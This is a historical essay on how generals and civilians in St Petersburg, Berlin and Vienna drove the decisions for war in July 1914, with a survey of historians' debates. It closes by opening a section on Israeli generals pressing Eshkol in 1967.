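The main document that seems to support the story is a telegram of 29 July in which Yanushkevich told Warsaw that general mobilization would begin the next day. Frantz could not establish what time he sent it, but thinks it was probably early in the day, with the Tsar's signed order already in hand, to give the districts notice. General Scheidemann, who commanded an army corps at Grodno, mobilized it on 30 July, presumably because he had received a similar warning and acted too soon. Frantz could not prove that St Petersburg wanted its commanders to mobilize early.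 The evidence suggests that the generals were in a great hurry, but it does not show that they disobeyed the Tsar.

### The audience of 30 July

The next morning Sukhomlinov and Yanushkevich tried again by telephone. The historian Gordon Martel writes in *The month that changed the world* that they told the Tsar partial mobilization was a mistake and that he refused to change his mind. After this second failure in about twelve hours, Yanushkevich turned to Sazonov.

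According to Frantz, Yanushkevich persuaded Sazonov to explain the political dangers of partial mobilization to the Tsar. He argued that the Kaiser might use the time to extract a promise of neutrality from France. The Kaiser would then declare war, taking advantage of a Russian army stuck halfway through an improvised mobilization. As the generals' case passed to a civilian, it changed from an argument about reservists and railways to a forecast of German and French policy, on which the Tsar would expect to hear from his foreign minister.

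Sazonov described what followed in a French magazine thirteen years later, and *Tsar and the War* (Taranaki Daily News, 1927) summarized his account. He telephoned the palace at Peterhof from Yanushkevich's office. After some minutes Nicholas, who was unused to telephones, came on the line and asked who was calling and from where. Sazonov did not recognize his voice at first. He said that he had an urgent report, and the Tsar received him at three o'clock.

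Nicholas looked tired and anxious. He asked whether General Ilya Tatishchev, his personal representative at the Kaiser's court, could sit in, since Tatishchev was about to leave for Berlin. Sazonov agreed but doubted that the general could still make the journey. The Tsar asked if he thought it was already too late, and Sazonov said yes.

In a new telegram that had arrived that morning, Kaiser Wilhelm said that he could not go on mediating if Russia continued to mobilize against Austria-Hungary, and that the Tsar would be responsible for the outcome. Nicholas was offended. He pointed out that Austria-Hungary had mobilized first, which the Kaiser had not mentioned. He said that stopping even the partial mobilization would be madness because it would leave Russia disarmed before Austria. His anger helped Sazonov but did not settle the question, because refusing to cancel the partial mobilization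 did not commit the Tsar to a general one.

Sazonov argued that war had become almost inevitable because Germany was set on it. In Martel's summary, he said the Germans could easily have made Austria-Hungary see reason if they had wanted peace. He also assured Nicholas that neither God nor later generations of Russians could blame him for the bloodshed. This mattered to Nicholas, who had spoken of the thousands he would be sending to their deaths. After a long silence, the Tsar said that Sazonov was right and that Russia could only prepare to repel an attack. He told him to pass the mobilization order to the chief of the general staff.

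Sazonov had reasons to tell the story as he did. He was an exile defending himself against the charge of having helped to start the war, and in his version both he and the Tsar had run out of alternatives. He might also have exaggerated his part in persuading Nicholas. But he admitted that Yanushkevich had sent him, and Dobrorolski, who wanted to credit the generals, agreed that Sazonov obtained the order. Their agreement on that point is good evidence because they had opposing interests.

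The generals therefore influenced the Tsar mainly through Sazonov. Without their pressure, Sazonov would probably have kept to partial mobilization, which he had favored for most of the week, and he would have had less reason to insist on an answer that day. On their own, the generals had only a technical argument about what partial mobilization would do to the army, and Nicholas had already rejected it. Sazonov was in charge of the negotiations, so when he said that diplomacy had failed, the Tsar had no adviser of equal standing to contradict him. Krivoshein, the other powerful civilian, also wanted general mobilization.

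### The telephone

Many histories end this episode with Sazonov ringing Yanushkevich from the palace to tell him that he could now smash his telephone. Before Sazonov's audience with the Tsar, Yanushkevich had said that if the Tsar agreed, he would smash his telephone and make sure nobody could find him to give a contrary order. The story comes from the foreign ministry's diary for July 1914, kept by Baron Schilling, the head of Sazonov's chancellery, and published in English as *How the war began in 1914* (Bridge and Shilling, 1925). Schilling worked closely with Sazonov, so the remark may well be genuine.

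Other accounts of the call differ. In Dobrorolski's, Sazonov told Yanushkevich to issue his orders and then disappear for the whole day. The newspaper's summary of Sazonov's own article doesn't include the telephone joke. There is no good evidence that Yanushkevich broke anything, but the two early versions agree that both men feared a second cancellation and wanted to put the chief of the general staff out of the Tsar's reach. The foreign minister was therefore party to a plan to keep the Tsar from countermanding his own order.

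Dobrorolski, writing from memory some years later, placed Sazonov's call at about one o'clock, which cannot be right if the audience began at three. Martel dates the decree to 5 p.m., and Dobrorolski says the order for general mobilization went out a few minutes after six.

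## How did the German chancellor and general staff come to work against each other?

On 30 July 1914, the day the Tsar ordered general mobilization, Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg was urging Austria-Hungary to negotiate while Moltke, the chief of the German general staff, was urging it to mobilize against Russia. The two men had not been at odds at the start of the month. Bethmann had accepted the risk of a European war partly because his generals thought Germany could still win one. They came to disagree at the end of July, when Bethmann realized that Britain would probably fight too, while Moltke was more worried about how far Russia's preparations had advanced.

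### "The sooner, the better"

On Sunday 8 December 1912 Kaiser Wilhelm II summoned Moltke and the heads of the navy to the palace. His ambassador in London had reported a British warning that Britain would come to France's aid if Germany attacked it. Admiral Georg von Müller, head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet, described the discussion in his diary, which is translated in German History in Documents and Images' *The “War Council” (December 1912)*. Moltke said he considered war inevitable, "the sooner, the better", but that the government should do more to make a war against Russia popular. The navy secretary, Alfred von Tirpitz, wanted to put off a major war for a year and a half. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready then either, and that the army's position would get worse in the meantime because Germany's opponents could arm faster.

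Müller wrote that the meeting had "almost no results". He noted that Moltke wanted war soon but had not proposed the obvious next step, an ultimatum to Russia or France. Bethmann was not there, and Müller wrote to him that afternoon only about influencing the press. The diary is good evidence of what Moltke believed, but it records no decision to go to war, and in practice Tirpitz got the delay he wanted.

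Moltke tried again in the spring of 1914, this time with a civilian, the foreign secretary Gottlieb von Jagow. Mental Floss dates the conversation to a week after Moltke met Conrad in May. According to Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, Moltke told Jagow that Germany must wage a preventive war while it still had "a reasonable chance in the struggle". Jagow refused. The account comes from Jagow's own papers, and he had an obvious interest in showing that he had rejected the idea, but it matches what Moltke had said in front of Müller. Moltke's deputy, Georg von Waldersee, wrote in the same month that Germany had no reason to avoid a war and a good chance of winning it quickly.

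Mombauer (2016), in *Conclusion. Myths and Realities*, argues that Moltke's constant advocacy of war did much to make the mood in Germany more warlike. She rejects the view in some older histories that he was a weak and reluctant commander. But for a year and a half no one with the authority to start a war acted on his advice.

### Bethmann's calculated risk

Bethmann did not seek the war Moltke recommended. On 4 June 1914 he told the Bavarian envoy in Berlin that a preventive war would topple several thrones. But a month later he promised Austria-Hungary German support whatever it decided to do about Serbia.

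Bethmann's assistant, Kurt Riezler, recorded the reasons in a diary on which Jarausch bases much of his account. Bethmann told Riezler that Russia was growing stronger every year and that Germany's position would be untenable once Russia had finished its strategic railways in Poland. Austria-Hungary was getting weaker and might look for other allies if Germany held it back again. Bethmann saw three possible outcomes. The best was a short local war in which Austria-Hungary punished Serbia while the other powers stayed out, perhaps splitting Russia from France and Britain. The second was a continental war against Russia and France, which he was willing to risk because the general staff gave Germany a good chance of winning. The third was a world war with Britain also against Germany, which he thought unacceptable.

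Historians have questioned how far Riezler rewrote these entries, which survive on loose sheets, unlike most of the diary. But Bethmann himself said much the same in 1918, when he told a liberal politician that the war had been a preventive war "in a certain sense". He blamed, among other things, the military's claim that Germany could still fight without being defeated but would not be able to in two years. The general staff had put this forecast in writing. The foreign ministry received two of its papers, one on Russia's railways and one on Russia's growing power, just before the Austrian envoy arrived in July to ask for support. Bethmann therefore accepted the generals' forecast but hoped to avoid the war they thought it justified.

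Bethmann was counting on British neutrality, which was hardly possible under the army's only plan. The march through Belgium was likely to bring in Britain, which had guaranteed Belgian neutrality and did not want Germany on the Channel coast. Bethmann knew about the march in general terms but, Jarausch finds, did not grasp its diplomatic consequences. The foreign ministry had tried and failed to have the plan changed in 1913. Bethmann should have made the plan's effect on Britain his first question to the general staff in July 1914, but there is no sign that he did. Riezler thought that he had "absolutely no talent for dealing with the military".

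Moltke was taking a cure at Karlsbad when the Kaiser and Bethmann promised to support Austria. The war minister, Erich von Falkenhayn, wrote to him that he doubted the Austrians were serious, that the chancellor seemed to doubt it too, and that the next few weeks would bring no decision. Other officers around the Kaiser thought Russia would stay out. The officers thus encouraged the gamble at the start, but they did not have to force it on the Kaiser or Bethmann.

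The gamble also depended on speed. Bethmann wanted Austria-Hungary to act while Europe was still shocked by the murder, then make friendly gestures to the other powers, but Vienna did not deliver its ultimatum until 23 July. By 26 July Moltke was drafting the demand that Belgium let German troops through, according to *The First World War*. On the 28th the Kaiser read Serbia's conciliatory reply and decided that Austria-Hungary no longer needed a war. He thought it could occupy Belgrade, just across its border, until Serbia carried out its promises. Falkenhayn wrote in his diary that he told the Kaiser the affair was no longer under the Kaiser's control.

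### What Moltke argued on 29 July

In his memorandum to Bethmann, Moltke described a chain of mobilizations in which each government would have to react to the last. Austria-Hungary had mobilized only eight army corps. If it marched into Serbia, it would also face a much larger Russian force, so it would have to mobilize the other half of its army. Moltke thought this would make a clash with Russia inevitable and oblige Germany, as Austria-Hungary's ally, to mobilize too. Russia would then mobilize its remaining districts and claim that Germany was attacking it. France would have to honor its treaty with Russia, and "the mutual destruction of the civilized states of Europe" could begin. He wrote that only a miracle could prevent a war that would ruin European civilization for decades.

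Moltke had wanted a war for years and now predicted that it would be a catastrophe. He may have believed both, if he thought the war was coming anyway and would be worse for Germany later. But the sequence of events he predicted was less inevitable than he made it look. It began with Austria-Hungary marching into Serbia, which its army had not yet done on 29 July. The Kaiser had suggested the day before that it should stop at Belgrade, and the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, was considering a similar idea. Moltke did not discuss whether Germany could get Austria-Hungary to stop there. He also expected Russia to mobilize fully only after Germany had, and to blame Germany for the war. Instead Russia ordered general mobilization first, which gave Bethmann the justification he wanted.

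At the end, Moltke asked the government to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk a war with Germany, but he did not explicitly ask for mobilization. He said Russian and French preparations were making Germany's military situation less favorable "by the day".

This claim put pressure on Bethmann that a plain request for war would not have, because he could have answered such a request with political arguments, as Jagow had in the spring. He had no means of checking how quickly Germany's position was getting worse, and Moltke gave him no figure. Germany might have had time for another week of talks if it was losing only a few hours' lead each day, but not even for another day if the loss was much greater. Bethmann therefore had to treat every day of diplomacy as a military loss, even when the talks were making progress. Moltke had said the same about the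 arms race in 1912, but that loss built up over years and left time to respond by raising more troops. In July 1914 almost the only response that would stop the loss was to mobilize.

Moltke had reason to worry, because his plan depended on speed and Russia was already preparing in secret. But Germany would have lost much less by waiting if it had planned to stay on the defensive in the first weeks.

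### Why Bethmann wanted Russia to move first

On 29 July news of Russia's partial mobilization reached Berlin. Falkenhayn, with mild support from Moltke, wanted the government to declare a "state of imminent danger of war", the last step before mobilization. According to *Friday July 31* (2013), the army would then secure the borders and railways, take control of the post, telegraph and telephones, and recall soldiers on leave, and everyone would expect mobilization within 48 hours.

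Bethmann refused, arguing that Britain would stand aside only if Russia mobilized first. The two generals gave way for the moment. Bethmann did warn St Petersburg and Paris to stop their preparations, which was close to what Moltke had asked for, but the warning to Russia only made Sazonov readier for general mobilization.

Bethmann also had the German public in mind. The Social Democrats were the largest party in the Reichstag, and they might have opposed a war that Germany had started, or even called strikes. Bethmann told the Kaiser that Russia must "ruthlessly be put into the wrong". Some generals wanted to arrest the party's leaders. Bethmann stopped them and talked in confidence to Albert Südekum, a moderate Social Democrat, who assured him on 29 July that the party planned no strikes or sabotage.

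Bethmann's peace efforts over the next two days are hard to interpret. They might prevent war if Austria-Hungary accepted mediation, but if it refused or Russia mobilized, they would at least make Germany appear to have tried. Jarausch thinks that Bethmann sincerely wanted to avoid a general war once he saw that Britain might join it. Late on 29 July he made the British ambassador a clumsy offer that Germany would take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral. He did not include the French colonies or promise to respect Belgian neutrality. Soon afterward he read a telegram from his ambassador in London with Grey's warning that Britain could not stand aside for long if France became involved. Within hours he sent Vienna sharp messages, which he would have had little reason to do if he cared only about appearances.

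### Two messages to Vienna

Bethmann telegraphed instructions to his ambassador in Vienna at about 3 a.m. on 30 July, and the ambassador read them to Foreign Minister Berchtold over breakfast. Berchtold listened "pale and silent", according to Martel. Moltke sent his message to Conrad that afternoon.

| | Bethmann Hollweg | Moltke |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | About 3 a.m., 30 July | Afternoon of 30 July |
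| Reached Berchtold | Breakfast, 30 July | Morning of 31 July |
| What Austria-Hungary should do | Accept mediation and be content with occupying Belgrade | Mobilize the whole army against Russia |
| What Germany would do | Honor the alliance, but not let Vienna drag it into a world war | Mobilize as well |

Moltke was still fairly calm on the morning of 30 July. At one o'clock he urged Bethmann to act, without success. That afternoon, according to *July 30th, 1914* (2014), he learned that Conrad was sending the Austro-Hungarian Second Army to Serbia, which would leave only twenty-five divisions facing Russia in Galicia. This alarmed him because he was leaving only one German army in the east and relied on the Austrians to help it hold the Russians. There was still time to change the arrangement, since Conrad had always said that he could stop or reroute his trains without much loss until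 the fifth day of mobilization, as *The First World War* explains.

Moltke could ask Conrad, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, to turn his army around, but he had no authority to promise that Germany would mobilize, because neither the Kaiser nor the chancellor had yet agreed to it. Jarausch calls the telegram unauthorized. Moltke was using his own channel to offer what his government was refusing, though this was not quite disobedience, since he did not answer to Bethmann and nobody had forbidden him to write to Conrad.

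When Berchtold saw Moltke's telegram on the morning of 31 July, he asked who governed in Berlin, Moltke or Bethmann, according to Conrad's memoirs. Conrad also wrote that Berchtold said he had feared Germany was backing out but now felt reassured. According to *July 31st, 1914* (2014), Berchtold took Moltke's message as the more definite of the two and joined Conrad in asking Franz Joseph for general mobilization. The Emperor agreed shortly after noon.

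Moltke's telegram did less to overturn the chancellor's policy than it appears to have done. Franz Joseph, Berchtold and Conrad had already met on the afternoon of 30 July and agreed on general mobilization in principle. They meant to issue the order on 1 August, with 4 August as the first day of mobilization. Mental Floss dates the general mobilization itself to the evening of 30 July. After the telegram they issued the order on 31 July, a day sooner than planned, but 4 August remained the first day because the railways could not start earlier. The telegram could not have influenced Russia either, because the Tsar's order went out on the evening of 30 July.

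The assurance of German support may have done more harm to the chance of mediation. Berchtold had answered Bethmann's message by telling the Russians he was willing to talk but would not give up any of the demands on Serbia. He had never shown much interest in stopping at Belgrade, and the assurance gave him no reason to consider it.

By then Bethmann himself had weakened the pressure on Vienna. At nine in the evening on 30 July he sent another strong telegram telling the Austrians to accept Grey's proposal. At 11:20 he told his ambassador not to act on it. He wrote in a draft explanation that the general staff had just told him of preparations by Germany's neighbors, especially in the east, that called for a quick decision. Moltke's influence on Bethmann that evening probably mattered more than Moltke's telegram to Conrad, because it stopped the one strong message that might still have reached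 Berchtold before the Austrian order went out.

### The deadline of noon on 31 July

On the evening of 30 July Falkenhayn and Moltke demanded that Bethmann say when he would decide, and he promised an answer by noon the next day. Falkenhayn had pushed for the first military measures since the 29th, when Moltke was still hesitating. Now that Moltke, the chief of the general staff, agreed with Falkenhayn, Bethmann had no influential officer on his side. The chancellor could have appealed to the Kaiser, but Wilhelm was no longer willing to mediate. He had been furious since the morning of the 30th, when he learned that Russia's military measures had begun five days earlier.

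The generals did not need their deadline in the end, because the German ambassador's telegram confirming Russian general mobilization arrived at about 11:40. Reports of it had already been coming in from the border. Jarausch puts the confirmation at nine o'clock, but *Friday July 31* puts Bethmann's agreement only minutes before noon, which fits the telegram better. The government declared the state of imminent danger of war and sent Russia an ultimatum with a twelve-hour limit. General Karl von Wenninger, Bavaria's military representative in Berlin, went to the war ministry and saw beaming faces and officers shaking hands in the corridors.

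Bethmann was less reluctant by this point than Jarausch suggests in writing that he could no longer hold out against Moltke and that military necessity took over. Russia had mobilized first, as Bethmann had said all along it must, and he had accepted the soldiers' view of what would have to follow. On 23 July, according to Riezler, he said that if Russia mobilized, Germany could hardly go on talking, because it would "have to strike immediately" to have any chance of winning. He had promised the generals a decision at noon, but it is uncertain what he would have decided without the news from Russia, and he could still have refused them.

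### The Kaiser's halt order

At about five o'clock on 1 August the Kaiser signed the order for general mobilization. Falkenhayn thought it was premature to declare war on Russia and went to the foreign ministry to stop the declaration, but he was too late. Moltke was on his way back to his office with the mobilization order when a messenger recalled him to the palace.

Prince Lichnowsky, the German ambassador in London, had telegraphed that he understood Grey to be suggesting that if Germany did not attack France, Britain would stay neutral and keep France neutral too. Bethmann seized on this, and the delighted Kaiser told Moltke that they could now simply march east with the whole army.

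Moltke told the Kaiser that sending the whole army east instead was impossible. He said that nobody could improvise the deployment of a million men, that the plan had taken a year of hard work, and that if the Kaiser insisted he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without supplies. The Kaiser said that Moltke's uncle would have given him a different answer. The uncle, the elder Helmuth von Moltke, had beaten Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. After a heated argument, they agreed that the army would finish assembling in the west as planned and could send troops east afterward.

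The 16th Division at Trier was to cross into Luxembourg that night to take the railways. Bethmann said this must not happen because it would wreck the British offer. Moltke protested that the army needed the railways, but the Kaiser, without consulting Moltke further, had an adjutant order the division to halt.

Moltke went home in a state of collapse, and his wife thought he had suffered a stroke. He wept, and when an officer brought him the written halt order for the division, he refused to sign it. Falkenhayn wrote in his diary that Moltke was a broken man because the order showed that the Kaiser still hoped for peace. At about eleven that night the Kaiser sent for Moltke again. King George V had telegraphed that there must have been a misunderstanding and Britain had made no such offer. The Kaiser, who had already gone to bed, told Moltke he could now do as he liked, and Moltke ordered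 the division into Luxembourg.

Most of these details come from an account Moltke wrote in November 1914, after his campaign in France had failed and he had lost his command. It suited him to blame his decline on harm the Kaiser had done him before the fighting began. But Falkenhayn, who disliked Moltke and replaced him, also described the breakdown.

The scene shows that the Kaiser could still overrule the general staff after he had ordered mobilization. He did so for some hours, with the chancellor's support, and the division at Trier obeyed. He could also have kept the main armies on the German side of the border, as he wanted, because they needed about two weeks to assemble. But he would have had to give up the surprise attack on Liège, and with it probably the whole plan for beating France quickly.

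Moving most of the army to the Russian front was much harder. General Hermann von Staabs, a former head of the general staff's railway section, argued in a 1925 book that it could have been done. Using detailed tables, he calculated that the railways could have brought four of the seven western armies east by the middle of August. But Staabs had years to work on the problem, while Wilhelm Groener, who ran the section in 1914, would have had one night. The railways could carry troops between fronts, as they did in late August when Moltke sent two army corps from Belgium to East Prussia. But those corps were a small fraction of the army, and they moved after the first deployment was complete.

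On the evening of 1 August, Moltke was probably right that the general staff could not redirect the whole army to the east at once without chaos, but he had been in charge when the staff let its eastern plan lapse.

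## Did generals or civilians drive the outbreak of war in 1914?

Historians agree that monarchs and ministers took the formal decisions for war in Vienna, St Petersburg and Berlin, but they disagree about how much choice the soldiers had left these leaders and whether the leaders wanted the same war as the soldiers. On the evening of 1 August 1914, the Kaiser could halt a division at the Luxembourg border, but he could not send his whole army east because the general staff had no plan for it. Historians who think the generals drove Germany into war emphasize the lack of an eastern plan, while those who think the civilians stayed in control emphasize the halted division.

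### Ritter and Fischer

The German historian Gerhard Ritter blamed military planning. In *The Sword and the Scepter*, a history of German militarism that began to appear in 1954, he argued that the general staff had treated its war plan as a technical problem and that successive chancellors had failed to question it. When Russia mobilized, Bethmann had to attack in the west at once or give up what his generals considered Germany's only chance of winning. Ritter's best evidence is the plan itself, which made the invasion of Belgium Germany's response to a crisis in the Balkans. The plan explains why German diplomacy ran out of time on 31 July, but it explains much less about Bethmann's promise on 5 and 6 July to support Austria-Hungary, which no general was forcing him to make.

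The historian Fritz Fischer argued in *Germany's Aims in the First World War* (1961) and *War of Illusions* (1969) that civilian and military leaders in Berlin shared the aim of dominating Europe and accepted war to achieve it. He denied that the generals had overruled the civilians. He drew attention to a list of war aims that Bethmann approved in September 1914, which included taking land from France and Belgium. The list shows that Bethmann was willing to annex territory once the war had begun, but it is weaker evidence of why he risked war in July, because he approved it five weeks after the fighting started.

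Fischer's books caused a political scandal in West Germany. The historian Stephen Schuker writes in the forum by Jervis and colleagues that Ritter telephoned the foreign minister in 1964 and called Fischer's claims worse than the war-guilt clause of the Treaty of Versailles. The government withdrew its funding for Fischer's lecture tour of the United States, but American historians found him another sponsor.

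Trachtenberg checked Fischer's footnotes and found that several documents did not support the claims Fischer based on them. Fischer wrote that after the Kaiser's meeting with his military chiefs in December 1912, Bethmann saw the need to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. The memorandum he cited contains no such statement. In it, Bethmann called the army's and navy's armament proposals "entirely unfeasible" at first glance and forbade any press campaign for them. Fischer also quoted Bethmann as telling Prussian ministers on 30 July 1914 that Russia did not want war and that Austria-Hungary had forced it to mobilize. Fischer used this to argue that Russia's general mobilization was not decisive. But Berlin had no confirmation of the general mobilization until the next day, so Bethmann must have been talking about the partial mobilization.

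Two letters of 10 February 1913, cited by the political scientist Dale Copeland, are better evidence that the chancellor and the general staff agreed. Bethmann warned Berchtold that attacking Serbia would be a grave error when the conflict might later be settled on much better terms. Moltke told Conrad that a European war must come sooner or later but that "the aggression must come from the Slavs." Copeland reads both letters as advice to postpone the war. Moltke clearly meant this, but Bethmann could have been hoping for a diplomatic settlement.

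### Mombauer on Moltke

In *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* (2001), Annika Mombauer stresses the soldiers' part, as Ritter does, but she argues that Moltke and his colleagues wanted war and worked for it rather than being trapped by their war plan. Her best evidence is that Moltke repeatedly called for a preventive war, in front of the Kaiser and in private.

Copeland also cites Admiral von Müller's diary. On 1 August, when the Kaiser hoped that France would stay out of the war, Moltke protested that halting the western deployment would ruin the army, then said, "All we need now is for Russia to back off as well." Müller recorded no surprise from the others in the room. Copeland concludes that the leaders in Berlin feared peace more than war. Moltke may only have been joking bitterly as his plan collapsed, but he did not sound relieved that the war might shrink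 or disappear.

Moltke, like Conrad, was recommending a gamble because he expected the odds to get worse, and he was not sure of winning. When Conrad asked him in May 1914 what he would do if the western campaign failed and the Russians attacked, Moltke shrugged and said, "I shall do what I can." He added that Germany was not superior to the French. The historian Stig Förster, whom Trachtenberg cites, found that studies within the general staff had called the destruction of the French army "absolutely unachievable".

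Mombauer's evidence settles what Moltke wanted, but not how much influence he had. Moltke's general forecast about Russia probably mattered more than his proposals for war, which the Kaiser and Jagow had not taken up.

### Clark and McMeekin on the other capitals

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) shifted attention away from Berlin. Clark argues that leaders in several capitals made the decisions that led to war, and that lines of authority within each capital were often unclear. Monarchs, ministers, ambassadors and soldiers all influenced foreign policy, and other governments could not always tell who was in charge. On 31 July, for example, Berchtold asked whether Moltke or Bethmann was governing in Berlin. Clark also takes Austria-Hungary's grievances against Serbia more seriously than Fischer did.

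Critics think Clark is too easy on Germany. Schuker writes in the forum by Jervis and colleagues that Ritter could have written Clark's account of German policy with few changes. Trachtenberg, who admires the book, finds it strange that Clark ignores Bethmann's message to Vienna in the early hours of 30 July. The message was Bethmann's strongest attempt to hold Austria-Hungary back and is the best evidence that he and Moltke wanted different things by then.

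Sean McMeekin, in *The Russian Origins of the First World War* (2011), argues that Russia's choices mattered more than most historians admit. He stresses Russia's ambition to control the Turkish Straits and its secret military preparations, which began days before Germany took similar steps. A Russian military document of November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to calm the enemy's fears while the army got ready. On 29 July 1914 Sazonov falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany.

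These deceptions do not show that Russian leaders wanted war, since a government that expected to be attacked would also want a head start. Copeland points out that Russia's rearmament would not be complete until 1917 or later.

French officers were at least as eager as their German counterparts. At the end of July, General Édouard de Castelnau, the French army's second most senior officer, told his government that strategically it would never find a better occasion for war, though he privately thought the army would be technically better prepared in a year. Trachtenberg uses such evidence to argue that preventive thinking was not peculiar to Germany. Schuker replies that in France and Russia such thinking was largely confined to the military, which had little power there. If he is right, the main difference between these countries and Germany was how much civilians listened to soldiers.

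### Did the statesmen lose control?

Barbara Tuchman's *The Guns of August* (1962) popularized the idea that statesmen tried to turn back from war at the last moment but couldn't because of military schedules. Political scientists later developed more careful versions of this idea. In *Cult of the Offensive*, Van Evera (1984) argued that Europeans had come to overrate the advantages of attacking and to expect short wars.

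In 1991, Trachtenberg challenged the idea that statesmen lost control, arguing that they understood what mobilization meant and made their decisions for political reasons. Schuker accepts this part of Trachtenberg's argument and, in the forum by Jervis and colleagues, sets out the evidence country by country. The British cabinet made every decision itself. In 1912, the French prime minister, Raymond Poincaré, rejected General Joseph Joffre's proposal to advance into Belgium because it would have alienated Britain. When the Russian chief of staff said that mobilization could not be stopped, the Tsar answered, "stop it all the same." For Germany, Schuker cites the Kaiser's halt order of 1 August.

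The French example is especially revealing because Poincaré asked the question about Belgium that Bethmann failed to press. But statesmen could keep the final say without fully understanding what they were approving, as Sazonov did with partial mobilization and Bethmann did with the march through Belgium. Trachtenberg is right that the generals did not take the decision away from the statesmen, but he overstates how well the statesmen understood what mobilization would involve.

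In his later essay for the forum, Trachtenberg largely accepts that Russia's general mobilization cut short the search for a settlement. On 31 July Grey was prepared to tell France and Russia that Britain would not support them if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but by then it was too late. Trachtenberg adds, however, that governments had begun looking seriously for a settlement only because military preparations had made war seem likely. These preparations frightened Bethmann into negotiating, but they also helped his generals argue that there was no time for it.

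Keir Lieber went further than Trachtenberg in *The New History of World War I* (2007), arguing that newly available evidence undercuts the idea of an unintended war. He held that German leaders went to war "with eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, expecting a long and bloody conflict. He argued that they neither lost control of events nor attacked for fear that their enemies would move first.

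Jack Snyder replied the next year in Snyder and Lieber's *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (2008). According to defensive realism, states mainly want security, and many wars start because they are afraid. Lieber's evidence of deliberate choice does not by itself refute this theory, because a government can deliberately choose war out of fear. Copeland, for example, agrees with Lieber that Germany chose war but thinks the motive was fear of Russia's growth.

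Copeland presents his disagreement with Trachtenberg as one about how Germany's leaders ranked the possible outcomes. As he reconstructs Trachtenberg's position, they most wanted a local war in the Balkans, followed by a negotiated peace and then the status quo. A continental war with Austria-Hungary at Germany's side came fourth, and a continental war without it came last. Copeland moves the continental war with Austria-Hungary to first place and keeps the rest in order. On his account, the German government would have been disappointed by a peaceful settlement, rather than risking a general war to get something smaller, as in Trachtenberg's.

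Jack Levy took a middle position in 1990–91, concluding that war was already likely when the Archduke was murdered but that leaders had some room to maneuver, which shrank as the crisis went on. But Lebow (2014), in *What can international relations theory learn*, warns that leaders tended to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of other governments. A minister who wrote in his memoirs that he had no alternative may have believed it at the time but been wrong.

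### Wanting war, timing it and narrowing the options

"Driving" the outbreak of war can mean wanting war, determining when it began, or removing the alternatives. In 1914, different people often did these things.

| | Who wanted war? | Who set the timing? | Who narrowed the options? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna | Conrad, for years. By 7 July Berchtold and every other minister except Tisza also wanted war with Serbia. | Conrad's harvest leave ruled out an early attack. Berchtold then declared war sooner than Conrad wished. | The ministers wrote demands they expected Serbia to refuse. Conrad sent too many troops south. |
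| St Petersburg | Probably none of the main decision-makers, though the ministers accepted the risk on 24 July. | The Tsar, on Sazonov's advice, after the generals had pressed them both. | The general staff had no plan for a partial mobilization. The ministers approved secret preparations. |
| Berlin | Moltke. Historians disagree about Bethmann. | Bethmann made the generals wait for Russia to mobilize. The civilians then hurried the declaration of war. | The general staff let its eastern plan lapse. Bethmann promised Austria-Hungary support without settling the problem of Belgium. |

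Conrad and Moltke were the people who most clearly wanted war. According to History News Network, leaders in Vienna agreed that Serbia was a threat but disagreed about what to do, until Franz Ferdinand's murder and Germany's promise of support largely settled the question.

The generals had less control over the timing of the war than one might expect. In two of the three capitals, civilians declared war before their military advisers wanted them to. The generals clearly brought a decision forward only in St Petersburg. Germany's army was not ready to attack Russia on 1 August, but Bethmann said that international law required a declaration of war first. Copeland doubts this explanation and thinks the real purpose was to stop Russia and Austria-Hungary from reaching a settlement.

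The military staffs did most to narrow the options, usually before the crisis began. The essay collection *War Planning* describes planning before 1914 as continuous and often murky, carried out by anxious and poorly informed people who sometimes reversed course at the last minute. Bethmann could have challenged the general staff's 1913 decision to stop updating its eastern plan, but by July 1914 it was too late to prepare another.

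### What depends on lost or disputed documents

Most historians now accept that Germany and Austria-Hungary took a very large risk in early July, that Moltke wanted a war, and that Russia's early preparations made the crisis worse. Few still argue that generals simply took power from reluctant governments.

Bethmann's intentions are harder to establish. Jarausch notes that his papers, which were at his country house at Hohenfinow, did not survive 1945. An air raid on Potsdam in April 1945 also destroyed most of the Prussian army's archive, which is one reason historians still argue about German war planning. Since 1999 the historian Terence Zuber has denied that the Schlieffen Plan was a real war plan.

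After the war Bethmann gave different accounts of his policy. In a June 1919 letter to Jagow, which Jarausch quotes, Bethmann conceded that the war bordered on a preventive one but called it "absolutely false" that Germany had encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia. The historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte deny that Bethmann was thinking of a preventive war.

One of Copeland's main arguments depends on the word "still" in Riezler's diary. On 8 July 1914, according to Riezler, Bethmann said that Germany could hope to win if war came from the east, and that if war did not come, it "still" had the prospect of splitting its opponents. Copeland takes "still" to mean that splitting them was second best and that Bethmann preferred war. But people also say "still" when consoling themselves about a plan that may fail. The entry is also on one of the loose sheets that Riezler may have rewritten.

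Riezler's letters to his fiancée, which John Röhl and Guenther Roth published in 2016, are more reliable because he wrote them during the war. In one that Schuker quotes, dated 22 August 1914, Riezler admired how skillfully Bethmann had staged the outbreak of war. He wrote that the war was not exactly intended but had been "taken into account", and that it had come at the most favorable moment. This fits a chancellor who took a calculated risk better than one who had wanted a general war from the start.

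## How did Israel's generals press Eshkol to attack?

Israel's generals began asking for an attack on 23 May 1967. Eshkol nearly agreed on 25 May, refused on 28 May and again on the morning of 2 June, and accepted their case that afternoon. The records of what the generals told the government are much fuller than those from Berlin in 1914. The army took minutes when the generals met ministers on 2 June, and Israeli archives have since released those minutes and the cabinet's transcripts.

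### The near decision of 25 May

Eshkol learned at dawn on 23 May that Egypt had closed the Straits of Tiran. Israel regarded a closure as a cause for war, and the general staff wanted to act at once. Aharon Yariv, the head of military intelligence, argued that if Israel did nothing, it would no longer deter its neighbors and they would threaten its existence. Ezer Weizman, the chief of operations, warned that other armies would join Egypt.

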